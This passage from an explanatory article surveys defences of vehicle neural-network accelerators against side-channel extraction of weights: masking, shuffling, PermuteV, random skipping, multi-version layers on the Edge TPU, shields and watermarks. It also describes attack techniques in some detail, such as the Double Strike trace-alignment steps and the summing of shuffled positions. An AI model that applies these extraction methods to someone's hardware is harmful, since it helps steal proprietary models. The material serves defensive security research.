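- the attacks that the assessor tried, the number of traces each needed, and which weights they recovered
- the layers, signals and types of leakage that the assessor did not test.

A tester might then report a pass as follows: "We recorded 9 million traces per group beside the GPU at its production clock speed. No point in the first three layers exceeded the threshold. At any one point, the test had a 95% chance of finding a difference of 0.003 standard deviations."

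## Reducing leakage from the accelerator

If a vehicle computer fails a leakage test, its designer has to weaken the link between the weights and the signal without changing the network's output. Masking replaces each secret number with random numbers. Shuffling changes when each calculation happens, and some newer methods change which calculations happen. Masking and shuffling come from cryptography, but a driving network uses millions of weights for every image, so overhead that is acceptable on a smart card may be too high in a car.

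### Splitting a weight into shares

Masking splits a secret into random shares so that no single intermediate value depends on it. Suppose the hardware calculates modulo 256, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by 256, as an 8-bit register does. To hide a weight of 37, it picks a random number, say 200, as one share. The other share has to be 93, because 200 + 93 = 293 and 293 − 256 = 37. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the hardware multiplies each share separately:

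200 × 3 = 600, which leaves 88

93 × 3 = 279, which leaves 23

88 + 23 = 111 = 37 × 3

The hardware picks a new random number for each image, so over many images each share takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, whatever the weight is. An attacker who correctly guesses 37 and predicts 111 finds no correlation with the signal at any single moment, as long as the chip never adds the shares together.

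Weighted sums are easy to mask for this reason. The hardware computes the weighted sum of each set of shares separately, and the two results are shares of the correct total. This takes about twice the work of an unmasked sum. Sums in a real network exceed 255, so the hardware needs a larger modulus, such as the 2³² of a 32-bit register. Floating-point numbers do not suit this scheme because rounding each share separately changes the total.

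The remainder step is essential because the result would otherwise reveal something about the pixel. Without it, if a pixel has a value from 0 to 255 and the hardware subtracts a random number in the same range, a result of 200 is possible only when the pixel is at least 200. The remainder step wraps results below zero around to the top of the range, which makes every result equally likely whatever the pixel's value.

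ReLU is much harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the whole number, which neither share reveals. Signed 8-bit arithmetic uses 128 to 255 to represent −128 to −1. The number 37 is positive, so ReLU should leave it unchanged. If the hardware applied ReLU to each share, it would turn 200 (which represents −56) into 0 and keep 93, giving 93 instead of 37. To find the sign, the hardware has to add the shares bit by bit and compute each carry without ever having the complete sum in one place.

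Each carry requires an AND, an operation that gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An ordinary chip does this with one gate. Maji (2022), in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, shows a version with three shares per bit. The expression (a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ a₃) AND (b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃) expands into nine products, and the circuit also needs fresh random bits. The circuit is a threshold implementation, which means the products are arranged so that each part uses only two of the three shares of any input. This is necessary because signals inside a chip arrive at slightly different times, and a part that received all three shares could briefly combine them.

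Masking requires many random bits. The convolution in the earlier example has 401,408 outputs. If each output is a 32-bit sum with 31 carries, and each carry needs one masked AND and one random bit, ReLU alone uses about 12 million random bits per image, or 370 million per second at 30 images per second.

### Masked accelerators from 2019 to 2022

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) describes the first accelerator with this kind of protection. It ran a network for recognising handwritten digits on an FPGA. The network was binarised, meaning every weight was −1 or +1, so the hardware only had to add or subtract the inputs. The researchers split the inputs, rather than the weights, into shares. This hides the sums equally well, but it may not hide the weights as the chip fetches them from memory.

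MaskedNet took 2.8 times as long as the unprotected version and needed 2.3 times the area. Its summary says that attacks on the unprotected version can succeed with 200 traces, but the experiment that recovered weights needed about 45,000.

The same three researchers masked an entire network in *BoMaNet* (2020). It was only 3.5% slower than the unmasked version but took up 5.9 times the area. Maji's comparison lists the same design's delay as 101 times the original. The figures probably differ because the masked circuit takes a long time over each addition but can work on many unrelated sums at once, and Maji timed just 50 multiplications and additions.

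*A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) moved from FPGAs to a purpose-made chip and from binary to multi-bit weights. The chip stores the weights encrypted, decrypts them in a masked circuit and combines the shares only at the network's output. It had 1.64 times the area and 1.4 times the delay of the unprotected version. Energy per multiplication and addition rose by a factor of 5.5, from 2.1 to 11.5 picojoules. In *Tiny MIT Chip Aims to Protect TinyML and Edge AI Data*, Maji explains that the team reduced the overhead by skipping some steps, which made the network somewhat less accurate.

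The unprotected arithmetic unit failed the t-test after about 1,200 traces, while the protected one passed with 2 million. But a car's owner can record that many in 19 hours at 30 images per second. The chip was also designed for small sensors such as health monitors and ran at no more than 125 MHz.

An attacker can still defeat masking by combining measurements from the moments when the chip handles the different shares, a more demanding version of how Kraken combined several moments. The added difficulty depends on the noise. If the right guess has a correlation of 0.01 with the unmasked signal, combining two equally noisy shares gives a correlation of roughly 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attack needs about 10,000 times as many. An attack that took 250,000 traces, or 2.3 hours of recording, would take 2.5 billion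 traces, or 2.6 years.

Masking adds far less protection on a quiet microcontroller, where correlations can exceed 0.9. A GPU is noisy enough to benefit from masking, but doubling or quintupling the energy is hardest to accept on that kind of chip. More shares make the attack harder still, but the number of products grows with the square of the number of shares.

### Changing the order of the calculations

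Shuffling calculates the same numbers in a random order. If an operation is equally likely to be in any of n positions, it occurs at a given time in only one trace out of n on average. The correlation at that time is therefore n times smaller, and the attacker needs about n² times as many traces.

For a filter with 576 weights, n² is about 332,000. An attack that needed 10,000 traces would then need 3.3 billion. Recording them at 30 images per second would take 3.5 years.

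The attacker can do much better by adding up the signal from all 576 positions in each trace. The total always includes the operation of interest and noise from the other 575. The added noise reduces the correlation by a factor of only √576 = 24, so the attacker needs 576 times as many traces, or 5.76 million. A rival could record those in just over two days.

Adding up positions works only if the attacker can predict a value that does not depend on the order, such as a single product. A running total depends on the order because different products come before the target each time, but the final total is the same in any order. An attacker who controls the image could set all but one of a filter's inputs to zero, leaving only one product in the final total. Attacks on the Jetson Orin Nano already set unwanted inputs to zero for a different reason.

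Shuffling also leaves other information exposed. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that attackers could still identify the activation function by its timing when an earlier software method shuffled the multiplications within each unit. Shuffling within a unit also would not hide whether its ReLU was on or off.

### PermuteV

Software that shuffles a long loop normally uses extra instructions to choose the next step. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) moves this work into hardware. It adds a small circuit to Ibex, an open-source processor core, and modifies a compiler to recognise loops whose steps can run in any order. The processor then reads the number of the next step from the circuit with an instruction the loop already needs.

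PermuteV starts at a random step and shuffles the steps in small blocks of four or eight, because a circuit that could put 1,000 steps in any order would be large. With 16 steps, blocks of four and a start at step 3, it runs steps 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on until it wraps around to step 2. Neighbouring steps use neighbouring memory addresses, so small blocks also avoid slow jumps through memory.

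Narkthong and Xu tested a single loop that multiplied 16 inputs by 16 secret weights on an FPGA at 50 MHz. On the original core, each weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces to recover. With PermuteV, they recorded 1 million traces and tried two kinds of attack:

| Core | Weights recovered if the attacker already knows all earlier ones | Weights recovered without that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
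| PermuteV, blocks of four | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| PermuteV, blocks of eight | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The right-hand column shows the realistic case, because an attacker has to recover the weights in sequence. The attack always recovered the last weight when all the others were known, since the final sum does not depend on the order. Longer loops gave better protection, and block size made no difference at 48 steps or more.

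The added circuits increased the number of look-up tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, by 4% for blocks of four and 6% for blocks of eight. An earlier core, ShuffleV, which rearranges individual instructions and inserts useless ones, needed 23% more and ran 14% to 42% slower. Narkthong and Xu describe PermuteV's delay as negligible because the loop still has the same number of instructions. They did not run a complete network, and in their attacks they looked for each weight at its usual position instead of adding up positions.

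PermuteV might suit a small car controller that runs a modest network on an ordinary processor. An accelerator that performs hundreds of multiplications at once has fewer positions to choose from. Changing the order also slightly changes floating-point rounding, so the same image could produce slightly different outputs on two runs. Adding INT8 products in a wide integer register avoids this problem.

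### Skipping operations at random

Masking and shuffling preserve the network's exact calculation, apart from rounding. Approximate methods save work by giving up some accuracy, for example by using less precise arithmetic or leaving out multiplications that barely affect the result. If the device chooses at random what to leave out, the trace changes from one image to the next, and the developer seems to get both security and speed.

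MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025, randomly skips some pixels in the first layer. The developer marks each pixel as important or unimportant for the result. The device always processes the important pixels and skips each unimportant one with a set probability, such as 50%. The skips change the running total and the timing of later operations. If 20 unimportant pixels come before the target weight, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of skipped and processed pixels, and the attacker apparently has to guess the right one for every trace.

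Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to guess. The original code was not public, so they built their own version on a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. Each pixel caused one of three sequences of instructions, depending on whether it was important, unimportant but processed, or skipped. The sequences had different lengths and shapes in the trace. The attack used this as follows:

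1. Find the three patterns in the recorded signal.
2. Label every operation in each trace with the pattern that fits it best.
3. Set the skipped pixels to zero in the attacker's copy of the image, so that the predicted running totals are right.
4. Cut out the sections for important pixels and join them together, so that the same operation falls at the same time in every trace.

After this preparation, ordinary correlation analysis worked almost as well as on an unprotected device. The target layer had five units, and the researchers attacked seven weights in each. They used 50,000 traces per experiment:

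| | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| Protected network, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 |
| Protected network, with the preparation above | 24 of 25 |

The ordinary attack recovered 34 of the 35 weights when the countermeasure was off, missing one important weight. The improved attack missed the same weight, so the countermeasure probably did not cause that miss. The improved attack also recovered all 10 unimportant target weights, because the microcontroller leaked information about each one while processing the important pixel that followed.

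In these tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights in each unit, and they attacked only the first few weights of a tiny layer. These simplifications make the attack look easier than a full extraction, but they applied equally to the test in which the protection worked.

The randomness failed because the device leaked its random choices and never applied them to the weights that mattered most. Casalino and colleagues also outlined an attack on a version without the branches that leaked these choices. Important pixels are never skipped, so an attacker who can distinguish processing from skipping only has to look for operations that appear in every trace. If unimportant operations are skipped half the time, the chance that one appears in all of 20 traces is about one in a million. To prevent this attack, a skipped operation would have to produce the same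 signal as a real one, which would take up the time that skipping was meant to save.

It is also hard to say which pixels are unimportant in a car's camera image. The border may not matter for recognising a centred digit, but a child can run into the road from the edge of the camera's view.

### Retrofitting Google's Edge TPU

Most of these methods require a new chip or control over individual instructions. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) looked for protection that a developer could add to an Edge TPU already on sale, and they changed the model's training instead of the hardware. Some of the same researchers had demonstrated TPUXtract on this accelerator.

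One method is to train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. For each batch of training images, the program picks one version of every layer at random and adjusts only those. Each version is therefore trained to work with every version of the neighbouring layers. An extra term in the training objective makes the versions' weights differ more, since nearly equal weights would produce nearly equal signals. During inference, the device picks a version of each layer at random for every image.

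The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between alternatives, so the network must use arithmetic. To pick version Y from X, Y and Z, it calculates 0 × X + 1 × Y + 0 × Z. For convolutions, the compiler does not allow weights to change, so the accelerator calculates the output of every version, in random order, and multiplies the unwanted outputs by zero. These extra calculations account for most of the overhead.

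With the protection, networks took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in most cases and fell by 1.3 points at worst. For EfficientNet, the largest network tested, Kurian and colleagues protected only the first two layers, with three versions each, but the time per image still rose from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so the protection would make the network too slow to keep up.

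The researchers measured the remaining leakage with t-tests that compared fixed and random images. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, squaring the improvement shows how many more traces the test would need to reach the original result:

| Network and layer | Highest t before | Highest t after | Traces needed for the same t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, first layer | 155 | 152 | 1.04 times |
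| Digit network, second layer | 312 | 101 | 9.5 times |
| Small photo network, first convolution | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times |
| Small photo network, second convolution | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
| Small photo network, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 times |
| EfficientNet, first convolution | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| EfficientNet, second convolution | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |

All of these results are still far above the threshold of 4.5. Kurian and colleagues attribute the small improvement in the first layers of the two smaller networks to the input image, which the method does not hide. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the test cannot show how well the method protects those layers' weights. The researchers did not report trying to extract weights from a protected network.

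They also derived a formula for predicting the result. If t₁ is the result without protection, V the number of versions and d the distance between the two most similar ones, then t is at most

t₁ / √(c × d² × (V − 1)/V + 1),

where c is a constant that the developer finds from two measurements. The fraction (V − 1)/V is 1/2 for two versions and 7/8 for eight, so extra versions help little. In the second layer of the digit network, two versions reduced t from 312 to 101. Eight versions at the same distance would reduce it to about 78. To get it down to 4.5, the eight versions would have to be about 18 times as far apart.

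Kurian and colleagues tested the digit network with eight versions and a much stronger push to separate them. The second layer's t stayed below 4.5 for most of the recording, peaking slightly above it, while the first layer's still reached 42. But this test used only 20,000 traces, which take 11 minutes to record at 30 images per second. With 100,000 traces, as in the main test of that network, the same leak would give a t about 2.2 times as high.

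An attacker may be able to separate the versions instead of treating them as noise. Each version is a complete, working layer whose weights stay the same from image to image. If the traces reveal which version is active, the attacker could sort the traces by version and analyse each group separately, much as the Double Strike attack sorted operations. The t-tests do not rule out this attack.

A carmaker would also have trouble gathering the safety evidence. A 50-layer network with two versions of each layer has 2⁵⁰ combinations (about a million billion), too many for any test programme to cover. The carmaker could restrict the random choice to a short list of tested combinations, but that would make the traces easier to sort.

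### Costs and deadlines

A driving network must finish processing each image before the next one arrives. The last column applies each method's delay to a hypothetical network that currently takes 15 milliseconds and has a deadline of 33 milliseconds. These times only illustrate the differences, because the measurements come from very different devices.

| Method | Chip area | Accuracy | Time for a 15 ms network |
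|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.3 times | No loss from splitting itself | 42 ms |
| *BoMaNet* | 5.9 times | No loss from splitting itself | 15.5 ms |
| Chip by Maji and colleagues | 1.64 times | Some loss | 21 ms |
| PermuteV | 4% to 6% more look-up tables | No loss with integers | About 15 ms |
| Several versions of each layer | No change | 1.3 points lower to 0.6 higher | 39 to 84 ms |

The table omits random skipping because its protection failed. Skipping saves time on average, but the slowest case has to meet the deadline, so a designer would still have to reserve enough time for an image in which the device skips nothing. The same applies to random delays and changes of clock speed, which other researchers have proposed for disturbing the traces.

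Masking could use too much energy even where the delay is acceptable. If an accelerator's arithmetic uses 40 watts, multiplying that by 5.5 brings it to 220 watts, and the computer needs a larger cooling system. How much extra energy the other methods use depends largely on how much extra work they do. PermuteV adds very little, whereas the Edge TPU method calculates every version of a convolution and discards all but one result.

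Masking the whole network, including ReLU, protects against the most attacks. It defends the weights against correlation analysis at any single moment and hides the on–off states that Coqueret and colleagues used. Shuffling and multiple versions only raise the number of traces an attacker needs. None of these methods hides the architecture, because the layers still run one after another and take their usual time. PermuteV is the best choice for a simple controller with a small network because its overhead is small, provided it withstands an attack that combines positions.

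Training several versions of each layer is the only one of these methods that a manufacturer could add to an existing accelerator with a software update. The update would contain a newly trained network and a program that picks the versions. A GPU can choose between alternatives, so it could run only the chosen version and avoid most of the slowdown, although Kurian and colleagues did not test this. On an ordinary processor, a manufacturer can also change the order of operations in software, but this adds instructions. Masked arithmetic circuits and PermuteV's loop circuit require a new chip, so they cannot protect cars already on the road.

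### Shields and tamper sensors

A metal shield over the accelerator weakens its electromagnetic signal outside the computer. This helps against someone with an antenna in the next parking space but not much against an owner, who can remove the shield or measure the power supply instead. A shield inside the chip's package is harder to remove without damaging the chip.

Tamper sensors respond when someone opens the computer but do not prevent it. A typical design covers the circuit board with a mesh of fine wires and erases the keys if a wire breaks. Unlike the voltage sensors that detect faults, the mesh has to work while the computer is switched off, so it needs its own battery. Years of vibration could also crack a wire, which would erase the keys and stop the car's driving network from starting. The manufacturer could send new keys after an inspection, but the workshop would need a way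 to reset the sensor, which attackers would also look for.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen network but does not prevent copying. The developer trains the network to give unusual answers to a secret set of images, for example 100 patterns that never occur on a road, each assigned one of ten labels at random. An unrelated network would match about 10 of those labels by chance, so a product that matches 90 almost certainly contains a copy. A supplier could give each carmaker a differently marked network to find out whose copy leaked. To check for the mark, the owner must feed images into the suspected product and read its answers, which a rival's locked vehicle computer may not allow. Further training can also weaken the mark, and a thief who distils the stolen network into a new one using only ordinary road images may not copy the mark at all.
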